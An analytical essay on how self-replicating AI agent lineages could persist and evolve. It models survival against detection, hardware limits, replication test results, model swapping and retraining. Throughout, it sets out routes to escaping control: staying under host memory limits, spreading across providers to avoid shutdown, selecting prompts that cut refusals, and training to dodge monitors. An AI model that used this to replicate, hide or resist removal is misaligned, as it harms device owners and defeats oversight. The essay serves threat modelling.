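AI companies keep releasing better models, many of which anyone can download. A lineage of AI agents that adopts one gains capability it didn't evolve, a source of ability that bacteria and Avida programs lack. How much it can gain this way depends on what its copies carry and what machines they run on.

### Three kinds of lineage

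A lineage that carries its own weights copies its whole model, prompt and code to every new host. It needs no outside service, so no company can switch it off, but every host must have room for the model.

A hosted lineage copies only its prompt and code, and calls a model on a company's servers. The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* discusses the risk of such lineages using OpenClaw, an agent system in which a few text files define each agent. It argues that copying these files is far easier than stealing a leading model's weights, and that such agents might be as hard to shut down as computer viruses.

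A hosted agent runs on its host as a small program that exchanges text with a server, yet it can have the abilities of a leading model. In the earlier calculation, a bigger model stopped being worthwhile once defenders doubled their vigilance. A hosted agent's model takes up no space on the host, so the same increase in capability would still be worthwhile unless the provider charged too much for the better model.

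The weak point is the provider, which can read what the agents send, close their accounts or withdraw the model. Closing an account stops every copy that shares it at once. The comparison with viruses therefore holds only if the lineage can move between many providers.

A model-swapping lineage runs a model on its hosts and replaces it when a better open model comes out. Its copies inherit the habit of switching, along with a prompt and code that work with more than one model.

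| Lineage | What copies inherit | Footprint on the host | Who controls capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-carrying | Prompt, code and weights | Gigabytes of memory, heavy processor use when active | The lineage, starting from its ancestor's model |
| Hosted | Prompt and code | A few megabytes and some network traffic | The provider |
| Model-swapping | Prompt, code and the habit of switching | As for weight-carrying, plus downloads | Companies that release open models |

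A small model running on a host machine might also ask a hosted model for help. Zhou and Freeman tried this, but it made little difference. According to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a Chinese article on their study, the small models often didn't know what to ask.

### The floor and the ceiling

The capability floor is the least ability at which an average copy leaves one working successor before owners remove it. The floor rises as copying gets riskier. Suppose each attempt produces a working successor with probability *s*, and owners find and delete the parent after each attempt with probability *h*. A copy then makes 1/*h* attempts on average and leaves *s*/*h* successors, so the population can hold steady only if *s* is at least as large as *h*. Agents that succeed in one attempt in three can therefore persist when owners catch them after a quarter of attempts, but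 agents that succeed in one attempt in 17 can't persist even when owners catch them after only a tenth.

The hardware ceiling is the size of the largest model the available hosts can run. A lineage that runs its own model needs one that meets the capability floor and is no larger than this ceiling.

Engineers often round each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, to save memory. A model with 9 billion weights then needs 4.5 gigabytes instead of 18. By comparison, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports estimates that some leading models have more than 5 trillion weights.

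| Weights | Memory at 4 bits each | Time to send at 100 megabits per second | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | 40 seconds | A TV box with 4 GB |
| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 6 minutes | A laptop with 8 GB or more |
| 26 billion | 13 GB | 17 minutes | A desktop with 24 GB |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | 81 minutes | A data-centre processor with 80 GB |
| 5 trillion | 2,500 GB | 56 hours | 32 such processors |

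Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. One of them said a model as powerful as Claude Mythos can't copy itself for now because of the resources it needs.

The memory figures cover only the weights, and a host's own programs need memory too. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, describes running a model with 1 billion weights on a cheap home-automation computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second without disturbing the computer's normal work. A version with 4 billion weights needed an estimated 3.6 gigabytes, but only 3 were free. To go unnoticed, a model must fit in the memory that the host's programs leave free, because owners soon investigate when those programs stop working. The smaller model also made mistakes that could matter to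 an agent working alone. When asked to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of three devices it could control, it tried to do so.

Splitting a model across devices allows a lineage to run a larger model than one device could hold. Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion weights on 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. The devices must also exchange data constantly, which internet providers could notice. A lineage that splits its model gets more capability per copy, but each copy has a larger footprint and depends on more hosts that could fail.

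### What the replication tests found

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports Palisade Research's tests of whether agents could break into a server and leave a working copy of a model there. Each server had one simple flaw and no further defences. The success rates in the table exclude refusals. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the first number followed by B in each name is the number of weights in billions.

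| Model | Runs without a refusal | Share of those that left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 of 26 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 82 | 33% |

The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so they installed the 122-billion-weight Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore show skill at installing another model, not at self-copying.

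The 27-billion-weight Qwen model did better at copying itself than the 122-billion-weight one, but this is weak evidence that small models are better at it. If the two were equally good, luck would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. The smaller model was also a newer version and ran with different agent software. Although it needs less memory, it uses all 27 billion weights for each token, while the larger model uses about 10 billion.

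If refusals count as failures, the gap between 27% and 7% is too large to be due to chance. The larger model refused in 77 of 124 runs. Evolution would select strongly against refusal, because a copy that refuses to reproduce leaves no descendants. If some prompts led to fewer refusals than others, those prompts would soon become the most common.

Air and colleagues also showed that copies could make further copies. Starting from one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three more servers, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. Every copy received the weights, the code and the original prompt, making this a weight-carrying lineage of four generations, counting the ancestor. However, each server had a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which very few homes or offices have.

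When Zhou and Freeman tested cheaper hardware, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, got a language model running on 8 of 9 types. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), it installed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so this too was a test of installing another model. 爱范儿 reports an estimate that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours per installation if it ran on TV boxes, which fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that such a lineage would double in days.

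Sending the file would take only minutes of that time. The model would spend the rest working out how to run it on an unfamiliar device, so a model that made fewer mistakes could copy itself much faster. A weaker model could also copy itself much faster if it had inherited instructions for that device.

In the full test, an agent had to find eight machines set up to behave like Android devices and install a model on each. Among the open models, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence.

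Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experimenters had told the agents to spread and had left the machines open to anyone. The open machines are the more serious problem, and Zhou and Freeman themselves call their result an upper bound because the machines required no login. The instruction to spread matters less, since an inherited prompt can pass it to every copy, as it did in Palisade's test.

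A bigger limitation for evolution is that the directing model, GLM-5.2, ran on a separate server. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that it did so because the emulated devices were too small for it. The agent therefore spread much as a hosted lineage would, leaving behind small models that probably couldn't have continued without it. Those models fit Lewontin's conditions poorly because they didn't resemble GLM-5.2 in their ability to reproduce.

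The two studies set different tasks, which is why they seem to disagree about whether a model under 30 billion weights can complete the process. A powerful server with one simple flaw is an easier host than a cheap device with unfamiliar software. Small models have completed the process on good hardware, but nobody has shown one doing so on hardware that can't run a much larger model.

### Importing ability at the same size

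Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. According to 爱范儿, they reached this date by extending a trend in which small models had been gaining 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They call the result a rough estimate. A general index also may not track the particular skills that copying requires.

Palisade tested two versions of one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which have the same number of weights and ran on the same type of processor with the same agent software. The older version gained full control of the target server in 36% of runs and the newer one in 81%. The rise in complete copies, from none in 25 runs to 4 in 31, could be due to chance, but the rise in break-ins almost certainly isn't.

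A lineage that replaced the older version with the newer one would become more capable (*C(g)* would rise) while using the same amount of memory (the memory part of *F(g)* would stay flat), but the whole gain would be imported capability.

Imports could also save a lineage that would otherwise die out. In the footprint model, after defenders doubled their vigilance, a population of a thousand copies lasted about 53 months on average. If better models steadily raised the copies' yield by 5% a year, the population would instead stop shrinking after about 27 months, with about 240 copies left, and start to grow. The best footprint would have risen only from 4 to 5 by then. The lineage would need only the habit of switching models and enough skill to install the new one, without any useful mutation of its own. Qwen3.5-9B showed some of that skill when it installed Llama.

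Switching models has risks, though. A new model may refuse to do what the old one did, or handle the inherited prompt badly, and a download of several gigabytes may attract attention. An agent that survives by renewing one login gains almost nothing from a better model, so selection would favour copies that never switch. A lineage that does switch could even use better models to shrink. If a new model with 4 billion weights can do what used to take 9 billion, the lineage can use less memory and keep the same ability.

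### Blind, acquired and agent-directed adaptation

A lineage must adapt its own habits when conditions change, whatever model it uses. Lo and Zhao compare three ways of doing this. In the earlier example with two hiding places, the best split was 60/40 because defenders spared the first place 60% of the time. Suppose they used to spare it only 40% of the time. Copies that still follow the old 40/60 split lose about 8% of their growth per generation.

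In blind adaptation, which Lo and Zhao call Darwinian, each lineage keeps the split it inherited. The population improves only because copies with the better split multiply faster. In this example, the lost growth eventually halves about every 4.3 generations, but if these copies are rare at first, they take a long time to noticeably affect the population's growth. Making them ten times rarer adds about 28 generations to that delay. If none exist at the start, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation.

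In acquired adaptation, which Lo and Zhao call Lamarckian, copies learn and pass on what they have learned. Suppose they close a fifth of the gap to the best split in each generation. The lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls by 36% per generation and halves in about 1.6 generations. Learning can close the gap even if no copy starts with the right behaviour. As the learners improve, the better-adapted copies lose their advantage, so selection has less effect.

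In agent-directed adaptation, an agent also generates variants of its behaviour before learning, and an evaluator picks the best one. Suppose each variant closes between none and half of the remaining gap, with every amount equally likely. With one variant per generation, the lost growth halves in about 0.7 generations. With any number of variants, halving it still takes at least about 0.4 generations, because even the best variant closes only half the gap.

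| Type of adaptation | What changes | What sets the direction | Generations to halve the lost growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Shares of fixed variants | Survival | 4.3 |
| Acquired | Inherited behaviour, through learning | What the learning rewards | 1.6 |
| Agent-directed | Inherited behaviour, through search and learning | The evaluator and what the learning rewards | 0.7 |

The speeds are based on the assumption that both the learning and the evaluator aim at the best behaviour. An escaped agent would have to supply its own evaluator. If it learned only from failed installations, it would get better at installing but perhaps at nothing else.

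Zhou and Freeman's study gives an example of such narrow learning. They let new copies of Qwen3.5-9B inherit code, a working environment and short notes from earlier copies. Over six generations, success at setting up a model rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. The weights never changed, so the improvement came from inherited experience and would count in the transmission term of the Price equation. The notes might not help on a new kind of problem. They also lower the capability floor, because a copy with good notes needs less ability of its own.

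### Retraining or staying small

A lineage that runs its own model could also change the weights by training it. The usual method of training all the weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 144 gigabytes for a model with 9 billion weights. That is 32 times the memory the model needs to run at 4 bits, and more than any single processor in Palisade's tests could hold. A lineage of small copies would have to move to much larger hosts to train this way.

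Training an adapter takes far less memory than training the whole model, because the original weights stay fixed, but it still takes a lot of calculation. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much calculation as writing one, so training on 10 million tokens would take roughly as much as writing 30 million. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens a night would need 41 years to write that much. To train in a reasonable time, it would have to keep a processor busy for long periods, and a quiet agent avoids doing that.

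A large lineage could share one trained adapter among many copies. If one copy trained the adapter and 10,000 others used it, the training computation per copy would equal that of writing about 3,000 tokens, or a night and a half of work. Only one host would have to run the training, though the lineage would still need a way to distribute the adapter. In the storage-capture experiment, one round of training similarly served all the agents of the next version.

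A lineage can hardly compete on general ability, however, with the companies that publish models. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, a million times as many as in the example above. The lineage can download the finished model in six minutes. Even a large network of captured devices couldn't easily do the same training. The Kimwolf network had more than two million devices at its peak, and 爱范儿 reports an estimate that this many TV boxes could produce text about as fast as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors. Forty H100s in one building would need about 13 months to train such a model, at a typical 400 trillion useful operations per second each. TV boxes connected through home internet lines would take far longer.

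Retraining makes more sense for skills that companies don't teach, such as avoiding a particular monitoring program. But a lineage that trains its own adapter may have to give up those skills or train them again when it switches models, since an adapter generally works only with the model it was made for. Prompts and code move between models more easily, though the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did not always keep their gains when given a different model. A small lineage that switches models would therefore do best to get its general ability from borrowed models and keep its survival skills in prompts and code.
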